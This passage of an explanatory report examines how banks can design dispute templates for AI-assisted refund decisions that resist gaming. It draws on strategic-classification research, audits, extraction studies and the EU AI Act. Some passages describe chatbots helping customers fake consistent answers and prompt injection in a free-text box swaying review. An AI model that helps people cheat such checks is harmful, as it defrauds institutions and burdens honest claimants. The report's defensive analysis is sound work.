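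If false statements themselves carry a penalty, people can end up exaggerating instead of being vague. Blume and colleagues cite a model in which everyone overstates and the reader can still recover the truth exactly, provided the scale has no upper limit. Most fields do have one, since a customer who has already entered "police report", for example, cannot claim anything stronger.

### Moving the threshold

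Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, build their model around the cost of a false entry. Their opening example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' house, because that number predicts success. Parents who learn this can raise the number by buying books that nobody reads.

In the model, an organisation publishes its rule, and each applicant then changes her entries if approval is worth more to her than the change costs. The organisation wants its decisions to match the applicants' original features, so it has to choose a rule that gives the right results after everyone has reacted.

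Suppose a bank scores disputes from 0 to 100, and claims with a true score of 60 or more deserve a refund. A customer gains 1 from approval and loses 0.2 for each false point she adds, so she will add up to five points if that gets her over the approval threshold. There are 1,000 customers spread evenly across the scale, about ten per point.

With the threshold at 60, the 50 customers whose true scores are between 55 and 60 inflate them and get refunds they don't deserve. If the bank raises the threshold to 65, these customers can no longer reach it. The 50 customers with true scores between 60 and 65 can still reach it by inflating their scores, and they get refunds they do deserve. Every decision is now correct, although 50 of the records are false.

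This only works if every customer games the system. If half of them won't enter anything false, the old threshold produces 25 wrong refunds. The new one produces none, but it refuses 25 honest customers with valid claims. The number of mistakes is the same, but they now all affect honest customers. If the two kinds of mistake matter equally, raising the threshold reduces total harm only when fewer than half of the customers are honest. A threshold in between doesn't help, because each extra point removes wrong refunds and adds wrong refusals at a constant rate.

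In this example, even the valid claimants who inflate their scores add 2.5 points on average at a cost of 0.5, or half the value of the refund. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "social burden" for the cost that such rules impose on people who deserve approval. It finds a general trade-off in which rules that serve the institution better also increase this burden.

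The right threshold also depends on how much effort it takes to add a false point. If a chatbot halves that effort to 0.1 per point, customers will add up to ten points, and the 50 people whose true scores are between 55 and 60 can reach 65 again. The bank would have to raise the threshold to 70, which would put twice as many honest people with valid claims at risk.

Hardt and colleagues also showed how to combine several features. In a broad class of cases where the effort needed to fake a record has a simple structure, the best rule ranks records by that effort. If an applicant can reach two records with equal effort, she can present whichever one the rule prefers, so a rule gains nothing by distinguishing them. Without such a structure, finding even a nearly optimal rule can be computationally intractable. The researchers tested their method, without a language model, on spam reviews from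 a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the assumptions about effort were partly wrong.

### Entries that only some people can fake

Some entries can be faked only up to a point. A customer with no evidence might pass off an old receipt as a "document", but she can't produce a police report. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) models this by listing, for each true case, the reports that the person could make without being caught.

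If people can exaggerate by one step in the evidence field, whose options are "none", "document" and "police report", customers with nothing can claim a document, and customers with a document can claim a police report. The bank wants to pay everyone who has at least a document. If it pays everyone who selects at least "document", customers with nothing will select that and be paid too. If it uses the raised threshold described earlier and pays only those who select "police report", customers with documents can still get paid by exaggerating, while customers with nothing can't. But this pays the right people only if the customers with documents lie, because those who answer honestly get nothing.

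Green and Laffont found the condition that makes such lies unnecessary. Whenever A can pass for B, and B can pass for C, A must also be able to pass for C. If this holds, any result the bank can achieve is also achievable with a form on which every customer does best by answering honestly. The evidence field breaks the condition because a customer with no evidence can't pass for one with a police report, even though they can pass for someone who could.

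If a bank checks only the strongest entries by verifying every police report, customers who have only documents can no longer falsely claim a police report. The bank then can't distinguish them from customers who falsely claim a document, so it can't pay one group without paying the other. Verifying the documents instead would solve the problem, because honest answers would then be enough to separate the two groups.

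A changed entry can reflect a real change rather than a false claim. Qiu and Shan (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, compare applicants who only pretend to meet a requirement with applicants who respond by meeting it. They assume that the organisation's first priority is to avoid approving anyone unqualified. Under that assumption, the tests can match the real requirement if applicants really improve, but must be stricter if applicants only pretend, which also excludes some qualified people. For example, a customer who sees the field for earlier contact may phone the shop for the first time and settle the dispute there, which the bank has no reason to discourage.

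### Giving an entry less weight than it seems to deserve

A bank can also keep a field that people inflate but let it count for less. Frankel and Kartik analysed this in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. In their model, people inflate an entry more when it counts for more, and some are more able or willing to inflate it than others. This variation makes the entries less informative because the bank cannot tell how much to subtract from each one. If everyone inflated equally, it could subtract the same amount from every entry and lose nothing.

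Suppose, in a small version of the model, that the true strength of claims varies between customers with a variance of 1. The bank gives the entry a weight of *w*, and each customer's entry equals her true strength plus *w* times her tendency to inflate. This tendency has a variance of 2 and is unrelated to the strength of the claim. The bank subtracts the average inflation. Its average squared error is then (1 − *w*)² + 2*w*⁴. The first term is the error from giving real information too little weight, and the second is the error from gaming.

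| Weight on the entry | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (the bank ignores it) | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 1 (the bank takes it at face value) | 2.00 |

Taking the entry at face value is worse than deleting the field. If the bank kept refitting its formula to the latest entries, it would end up with a weight of 0.59, because that weight best fits the entries customers make in response to it. But a weight of 0.50 gives a lower error. Going slightly below the best-fitting weight barely affects the fit, and it improves the data by giving every customer less reason to inflate their entry.

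Keeping to that decision is difficult. Once customers respond to a weight of 0.50, their entries are more reliable, and the weight that best fits the new data is 0.67. An analyst who retrains the model will conclude that the field should have more weight. Customers will then inflate their entries more, and repeated retraining will return the weight to 0.59.

The clinic has the same problem. If it could promise to act on whatever urgency a patient wrote down, she would add only 0.1, because that would get her what she wanted. The clinic's error would never exceed 0.1, compared with a typical error of 0.18 when it tries to correct for exaggeration. Blume and colleagues report that, in general, a reader who can commit to a decision rule does strictly better. But a clinic that knows about the extra 0.1 will be tempted to subtract it, and once patients expect that, the promise stops working. A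 bank deciding on refunds could not use a promise to believe everyone, because it would have to pay every claim.

### Should the bank publish the scoring rule?

Promises like these only change behaviour if people know about them, which is one reason to publish the rule. However, customers can't aim at a threshold they don't know, which favours keeping the rule secret. Colombia's experience supports this, since the suspicious pile-up of poverty scores appeared only after officials had received the formula.

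Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy isn't a reliable defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. For example, if the threshold is a whole number from 1 to 100 and someone can get instant decisions on test cases, they can find it in at most seven attempts by halving the range each time. A fraudster can spread these attempts over several accounts, while a customer with one genuine dispute gets only one try. Hardt and colleagues do accept that some decisions may need secrecy.

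Secrecy can also make a defensive rule work badly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out that most of this theory assumes people know the rule and respond to it exactly. When they don't know it, they try to learn it and game what they think it is. In the example with the raised threshold, a customer with a valid claim and a score of 62 has to know she needs 65. If the bank has told her nothing, or a friend has told her that 60 is enough, she leaves her score at 62 and loses a refund she deserves.

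People can't always exploit a published rule. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) showed 100 people a bar chart of the exact weights a system used to predict college admission. Each person had to divide ten hours of preparation between two or four parts of an application, such as the résumé and the interview, with diminishing returns for each part.

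| Version | People who found the best plan |
|---|---|
| Two parts, similar weights | 21 of 27 |
| Four parts, similar weights | 14 of 25 |
| Two parts, unequal weights | 5 of 24 |
| Four parts, unequal weights | 1 of 24 |

When the parts had unequal weights, people spent too little time on the most important one, by an average of 2.1 hours with two parts and 4.1 hours with four. Many spread their time across the parts instead. With four unequal parts, 18 people spent time on the least important one, where any time spent was wasted.

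Ebrahimi and colleagues show mathematically that clumsy gaming can help or hurt the organisation. Some people with weak cases overshoot and get in by accident, while some with strong cases misread the weights and fall short. If enough of the people who fall short are qualified, the organisation would be better off with expert gamers. The experiment is limited evidence about cheating, because preparing for an interview is legitimate and the participants were advising an imaginary relative. They also worked alone, whereas a chatbot could do this arithmetic in seconds, so the protection that comes from human error may not last.

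The best-known field test of a published rule took place in Kenya and didn't involve language models. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built a smartphone app that recorded how people used their phones, much as some lenders' apps do. They first paid participants to change particular habits, such as how often they called or texted, to learn how hard each habit was to change. They then rewarded people according to what a formula inferred about them from their phone use. Some formulas came from standard machine learning, and others were designed to rely less on the habits that had proved easy to change. When participants knew how the formulas worked, the second kind predicted better.

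This is encouraging for published rules, because the researchers measured how hard gaming was instead of assuming it. But the phone recorded what people did, so they could fake a habit only by performing it, whereas ticking a different box on a form takes no effort. If every field on a form is equally easy to fake, a bank can't reduce gaming by giving more weight to the fields that are harder to fake.

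### Questions that are hard to game

A bank could also try to make the form too complicated to cheat on. Glazer and Rubinstein (2014), in *Complex Questionnaires*, proved that this can work against people who reason imperfectly. In their model, a would-be cheat looks at the sets of answers that lead to approval but notices only simple regularities in them. If the questionnaire is complex enough, the organisation can decide correctly about everyone who answers truthfully, while a cheat has almost no chance of success.

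For example, a form could ask three yes/no questions: whether the customer had her card that day, whether the charge was made online, and whether exactly one of those two things is true. Honest answers always contain an even number of yeses. Yet across the four acceptable sets of answers, each question gets yes and no equally often, and any two questions show all four combinations. A cheat who looks for patterns in one or two questions at a time finds none and has to guess, with a 50% chance of passing. Ten separate groups of questions like this would cut that chance to 1 in 1,024.

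AI help probably breaks this protection. A short program can find a pattern that links three answers, and current models can write that program. It is even simpler to ask a chatbot to invent a customer with a valid claim and answer every question as she would. The answers will then fit together because they describe one consistent story, so the cheat never needs to find the pattern.

In the experiment with models as reporters, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many categories the theory allowed. With this hint, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct category, with the right boundaries, in 84% to 99% of its messages, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. The four models that don't reason before answering never did. The models may have remembered the formula instead of deriving it, but their help would be just as useful to a customer. None of them used the strategy without the hint,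 so the theoretical result may still hold for customers whose chatbot doesn't offer such help unprompted or refuses to give it.

The complexity still burdens honest people without a chatbot. The theorem covers people who answer truthfully, but real customers sometimes misread questions. If an honest customer has a 3% chance of making a mistake in each of the ten groups, she has a 26% chance of failing at least one, and her record then looks like a cheat's.

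## How can a template keep context and still resist gaming?

A bank has better ways to protect its template than complicating the form, but each has a drawback and gives people seeking undeserved refunds a new tactic to try.

### Checking the entries that matter most

Verified fields protect against false entries. The bank can verify the amount and date of a charge with almost no work, because both are in its own ledger. Checking evidence takes more work, because the customer has to send a document and somebody has to read it. It also hurts honest customers who have nothing to send, such as someone who spent the day of the charge at home alone.

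If an entry needs a supporting document, a cheat can forge the document, which is riskier than ticking a box, or lie in a field that nobody checks. Verifying only the strongest entries, such as police reports, can backfire, so it makes sense to start with the field where a false entry changes the advice most often. A bank can find that field by testing.

### Asking for less where nobody can check

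The bank can't verify that the card stayed in the customer's purse. In theory, the more the reporter's interests differ from the reader's, the fewer categories an unchecked field can reliably distinguish, so customers asked "how sure are you?" on a ten-point scale would mostly answer ten. Offering two or three plainly worded options instead loses little information that the bank could have trusted.

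Fixed options lose some honest detail, and broad ones group weak claims with strong ones. A customer who left her card behind a bar for an hour can tick "with me" without feeling that she has lied. The bank can limit the damage with a rule that no unverified entry may turn a refusal into a refund on its own. But some valid claims rest only on the customer's word, and under this rule a person has to decide them.

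### Letting people say that nothing fits

If choosing "unknown" or "none of these" sends a dispute to a staff member, customers with unusual cases don't have to choose a false category. If 11% of a bank's 5,000 monthly disputes went to staff this way and each took 15 minutes, staff would spend about 138 hours a month on them, or most of one full-time job.

Many of those customers may not have unusual cases. Radiology Business' *‘Epidemic’ of free-text entry holding back radiology’s efforts to reduce inappropriate imaging* describes a review of the two most common reasons for imaging that clinicians had typed instead of choosing from a list. For 97% of these entries, the list contained a matching category. Rarer entries probably match less often, but habit accounts for some of the free text. A bank could show the customer the nearest category before it accepts "none of these".

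If staff are more generous than the software, customers with weak claims will choose "unknown" to reach a person. If the review takes three weeks, honest customers will avoid it by picking a category that doesn't fit. The bank should compare refund rates and waiting times for similar claims handled by staff and by the software. Staff can also begin by phoning the customer to ask the skipped question, rather than assuming the answer favors the customer.

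When a model fills in the template from a letter, its entries for missing information are especially likely to change with the prompt. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* compared three prompts that asked for the same 17 facts from hospital notes, each with the options "yes", "no" and "not documented". Of the disagreements between prompts, 98.1% involved "not documented", and 68.6% were between "no" and "not documented". If "not documented" triggers a review, the wording of the bank's prompt will partly determine who gets one. Where "no" and "not documented" lead to the same action, the bank can merge them.

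### Limiting and recording second attempts

If a customer resubmits the same entries, the bank can return the stored recommendation instead of rerunning the model, so resubmitting a borderline case no longer improves her chances.

The bank needs to treat changed entries differently because some corrections are honest. It could accept one correction and show any later one to an employee, along with every earlier version. The employee could then see whether the entry changed from "none" to "police report" a minute after the refusal or two days later with the report attached.

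People can still rehearse on a relative's account or with a chatbot that knows the rules. A strict limit makes the first submission more important, so it also gives a greater advantage to customers who get advice before they start.

### Random audits

Suppose a false entry always wins a $480 refund unless an audit catches it. Let *a* be the chance of being caught and *F* the penalty a caught customer faces beyond losing the refund. Her average gain from lying is 480(1 − *a*) − *aF*, which is negative only when *a* is above 480/(480 + *F*). If the bank only refuses the refund, *F* is zero and she loses nothing on average by lying, however often the bank audits. If *F* is $480, the bank has to catch more than half of all false entries to deter lying. If it catches only 10%, *F* has to exceed $4,320, and a penalty that large would sometimes fall on a customer who ticked the wrong box in good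 faith.

Audits are more useful for measuring gaming. If the bank investigates 400 disputes chosen at random and finds 24 with inflated entries, the estimated rate is 6%, with a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points. The bank needs this figure to know whether gaming has cancelled the template's advantage over free text. Random selection is essential because a sample of suspicious-looking disputes would miss inflated entries that look ordinary.

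Audits take staff time and inconvenience honest customers, though the bank can reduce the inconvenience by paying the refund before the audit ends. Once customers know about the audits, cheats have a reason to prefer entries that no investigation can disprove, such as where a card was.

### Reading the letter separately

To keep context, the template can end with a free-text box where the customer explains the case in her own words. The advising model receives only the other fields. A separate model reads the text and answers a yes/no question, such as whether the text contains a fact that could change the recommendation. If the answer is yes, a person decides the case.

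Suppose 100 disputes have identical entries, but in ten of them the customer had lent the card to a relative. If the reading model flags eight of those ten and nine of the other 90, staff review 17 disputes. If they decide all 17 correctly, the bank makes two mistakes instead of ten.

Prompt injection in the annex can't reach the advising model, but injection and ordinary wording can both affect who gets a review. A customer whose fields point to a refusal has a reason to write whatever will get a person to review her case. One whose fields already favour her will leave out unfavourable facts or leave the annex blank. The annex therefore protects honest customers with unusual cases better than it catches dishonest ones. It also works badly if the two models make the same mistakes, since cases on which they agree don't get a review, so staff should check a few of them.

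### Letting a model propose the entries

The bank could also let customers write a letter and have an extractor propose the entries for a person to confirm. A well-formed record can still be wrong, so *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (2026) uses human reviewers to compare extracted values, such as manufacturers' names in product recall notices, with the original documents.

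The reviewer's job is easier if each entry comes with its source. *EviStreams* (2026), a system for medical literature reviews, lets the reviewer expand any value to see the exact sentence and page it came from. Software can check that the quotation appears in the source. *What Are the Facts?* (2025), which extracts facts from criminal judgments, found that its model occasionally invented text, and effectively eliminated the problem by matching the output against the original.

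A real quotation can still mislead the reviewer. The extractor might support "card in the customer's possession: yes" with the sentence about the purse and ignore a later sentence about the nephew. A reviewer who reads only the quoted passage won't notice the omission. In workshops for *EndoExtract* (2026), a system for ultrasound reports, this kind of false reassurance was a main concern, because highlighted evidence can encourage people to skim. The system directs reviewers' attention to the fields that need interpretation.

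Hospitals have used this approach for ordering scans, including the University of Virginia, which introduced it in February 2020. A clinician types the reason for a scan, and the tool proposes categories based on that text and the patient's age, gender and recorded problems. The clinician can accept one, search the full menu, report that nothing matches, or leave the process.

*Streamlining Clinical Decision Support* (2021), a case study from the American College of Radiology, reports results for the first three months. Clinicians used the tool for 58.9% of orders, and it proposed categories for 91.7% of those. When it proposed categories, clinicians chose one of them 57.7% of the time. Multiplying these shares shows that clinicians confirmed a category the tool proposed in about 31% of all orders. The low acceptance rate suggests that they didn't just approve whatever the tool proposed.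 However, 21.3% of clinicians left the process before the program could score the scan.

Washington University in St. Louis added a similar tool to its emergency department's system in July 2021. The share of orders without a score then fell from 81% to 45%, according to *Impact of Predictive Text Clinical Decision Support on Imaging Order Entry* (2023). AuntMinnie's *Clinical decision support software gets a helping hand from AI* reports that the share of scored orders at the University of Pennsylvania rose from 31.8% to 50.9%. These are before-and-after comparisons, but both show a large increase in scored orders.

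These results show that more orders got a category, but not whether the category was correct. Washington University's system converts the text automatically when the match is strong enough, according to Radiology Business, so a person doesn't confirm every entry. Scoring more orders may not change decisions much either. Over six months, the university's program raised 522 alerts about unsuitable scans, and clinicians changed 18 orders.

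The clinicians also had little to gain from a wrong category except saved time. Suppose an extractor reads letters from 1,000 customers and makes 100 mistakes, half in the customers' favour and half against them. If customers confirm the entries themselves, they will correct the harmful mistakes, and some will accept the helpful ones. In the worst case, confirmation halves the number of errors and leaves only those that favour a refund. An employee should therefore confirm any entry that strongly affects the refund.

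### Wording can still sway the extractor

When an extractor fills in the template, wording can still affect what it extracts, before any advice is given. *Text2NGAC* (2026) tested this with a system that turns written security policies into formal rules about who may access what. One model paraphrased 40 sentences from each of three collections, and another removed the paraphrases that had changed the meaning. A single model then extracted rules from both the original and the paraphrased sentences.

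| Collection | Correct, original wording | Correct, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| iTrust (healthcare) | 80.6% | 61.1% |
| CyberChair (conferences) | 92.1% | 73.7% |
| IBM (education) | 66.7% | 52.8% |

The last difference could be due to chance. In the healthcare collection, the model got at least 19% of the sentences right in one wording and wrong in the other. A bank shouldn't expect exactly this rate, because the system's prompts and examples followed the original phrasing, while every customer's letter is new to the extractor. The full system, in which several models check each other's work, lost 7.9 points on the conference policies, but the test was too small to rule out either no loss or a loss of about 20 points.

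Extraction was also the weak point in a legal task. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (Dahl and Martínez, 2026) tested six models on formatting legal citations, a job with more than 500 pages of rules. The models got 42.6% right on their own and 75.0% when they only filled in fields and a conventional program applied the rules. The program made no mistakes on the same tasks when it received correct fields, so the remaining errors came from extraction. A bank with clear refund rules could use the same arrangement, but it would need to focus most of its testing on the extractor.

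Replacing the extractor requires a new test. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, switching to a larger model from the same company changed the main reason for admission extracted from nearly half of the hospital notes, even with the same prompt.

### The $480 template, rebuilt

Here is a version of the dispute template that uses these measures.

| Field | Permitted values | Source | Reason for the change |
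|---|---|---|---|
| Claim type | charge not made or allowed by the customer; wrong amount; goods not delivered as agreed; promised refund not received; none of these | customer | the returned jacket now has a category, and "none of these" goes to a person |
| Amount charged, and amount disputed | dollars | bank's ledger; customer | the review threshold applies to the full charge, so disputing $480 of $520 doesn't avoid it |
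| Days from the first statement to the complaint | whole days | bank's records | this is the period that the legal time limit uses |
| How the charge was made | physical card; card number only | bank's records | the card's location matters much less if somebody used only the number |
| Card on the day of the charge | with the customer; elsewhere; don't know | customer | a customer who doesn't know no longer has to guess |
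| Anyone else allowed to use the card or its number | no; yes; don't know | customer | this covers the nephew, and any answer except "no" goes to a person |
| Supporting document | none; relevant; not relevant | employee who reads the document | an old receipt no longer counts, and nobody can claim a police report without sending it |
| Merchant contacted | no; yes | customer | the bank can look up its own contact with the customer |
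| Anything else | free text | customer | a separate model reads it, and an employee sees it if there is a conflict |

No field has a default, and if a field is blank, the record shows whether the customer skipped the question or the bank never asked it. The customer still answers about six questions, because the bank supplies the rest.

The two customers with the $480 charge should now get the same record, but they may not. The hesitant one wrote that she had the card "as far as I know", so she may choose "don't know" where the angry one chooses "with the customer". Her hedging would then lead to a phone call from the bank, which is better than a refusal.

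The template also can't force a customer to admit that she lent her card. If she answers "no" and doesn't mention her nephew in the box, only an audit or evidence from the merchant is likely to reveal the loan.

### Four tests

A bank can test a template on resolved disputes whose correct outcomes it knows. It should run the whole process, including the extractor, and set its limits before it sees the results.

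The first test measures how much more scores disagree when the wording changes than when the same text is scored again. Priest's audit is a good example to follow. It measured the baseline by scoring each of 1,000 texts twice without changing them. Priest also tested the two models that checked the rewrites for changed facts. Each had to catch at least 80% of the changes that Priest had made deliberately, and they caught 98% and 99%.

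The second measure is fact sensitivity, which the tester can check with edits like Priest's. In that audit, GPT-4o-mini's payout rate was 91.5 percentage points higher for complaints with a documented bank error than for versions that blamed the customer. The tester should include facts for which the template has no field, such as the lent card. Otherwise the template will pass despite leaving out every fact its designer forgot.

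For the third measure, two people independently read a sample of disputes and count those that fit no category. The extractor's own count isn't reliable enough. In the study of hospital notes, 44% of the smaller model's labels and 26% of the larger model's were in catch-all categories such as "other".

The fourth measure is how much someone can gain by entering false but plausible values. The tester takes disputes that should be refused and looks for the entries most likely to win a refund, changing only what the bank wouldn't check. With so few fields, a program can try every combination. People using chatbots should try too, because they may find tricks that involve documents or the free-text box. The gain is the refund rate with the best false entries minus the rate with honest ones, multiplied by the amount in dispute.

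Suppose the bank applies these tests to the original six-field template. The bank has 2,000 resolved disputes of $480 each, 500 of which should be refused. All the results and limits are invented.

| Measure | Result | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement across wordings | 4% between wordings, 3% between repeats, so 1 point | at most 3 points | pass |
| Fact sensitivity | correct change in 176 of 200 edited disputes (88%) | at least 80% | pass |
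| Cases that fit no category | 120 of 2,000 (6%) | at most 10% | pass |
| Gain from false entries | refunds rise from 40 to 430 of 500, so 78 points, or $374 per dispute | at most 10 points, or $48 | fail |

Wording has almost no effect on decisions made with the template, but a customer with an invalid claim can raise her chance of a refund from 8% to 86%, a weakness that rewording letters would never have revealed.

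To find out which field to verify, the tester can fix one field at its true value and search again.

| Fields fixed at their true values | Refunds out of 500 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 430 | 78 points |
| Card in the customer's possession | 400 | 72 points |
| Claim type | 390 | 70 points |
| Evidence held | 160 | 24 points |
| Evidence held and claim type | 75 | 7 points |

Verifying the evidence helps most, but the template passes only if the bank also checks the claim type, for example by asking the merchant for proof of delivery. Checking the claim type alone would have seemed hardly worthwhile, because cheats could still use the evidence field.

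The fourth test assumes that everyone with an invalid claim cheats as well as possible, so it gives the worst case. Random audits show how many people actually cheat.

### What EU law asks about input data

The EU's AI Act has a rule that bears on the choice of fields. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use a high-risk AI system, called deployers, must make sure that the input data is "relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the intended purpose", to the extent that they control it.

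This duty doesn't apply yet. Under the amending law on EUR-Lex, it takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A system in use before the relevant date generally comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

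The listed uses include assessing creditworthiness, recruitment, and pricing life and health insurance, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A tool that advises on card refunds doesn't clearly fit any of these, but a template for loan applications probably does.

An organisation that replaces letters with its own form controls more of the input, so the duty would probably cover more of what its system reads. A form with no place for a common and decisive fact might then fail the relevance requirement. The paragraph doesn't mention whether entries are true, so it doesn't explicitly protect against false ones. Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months and to assign competent people to oversee the system.
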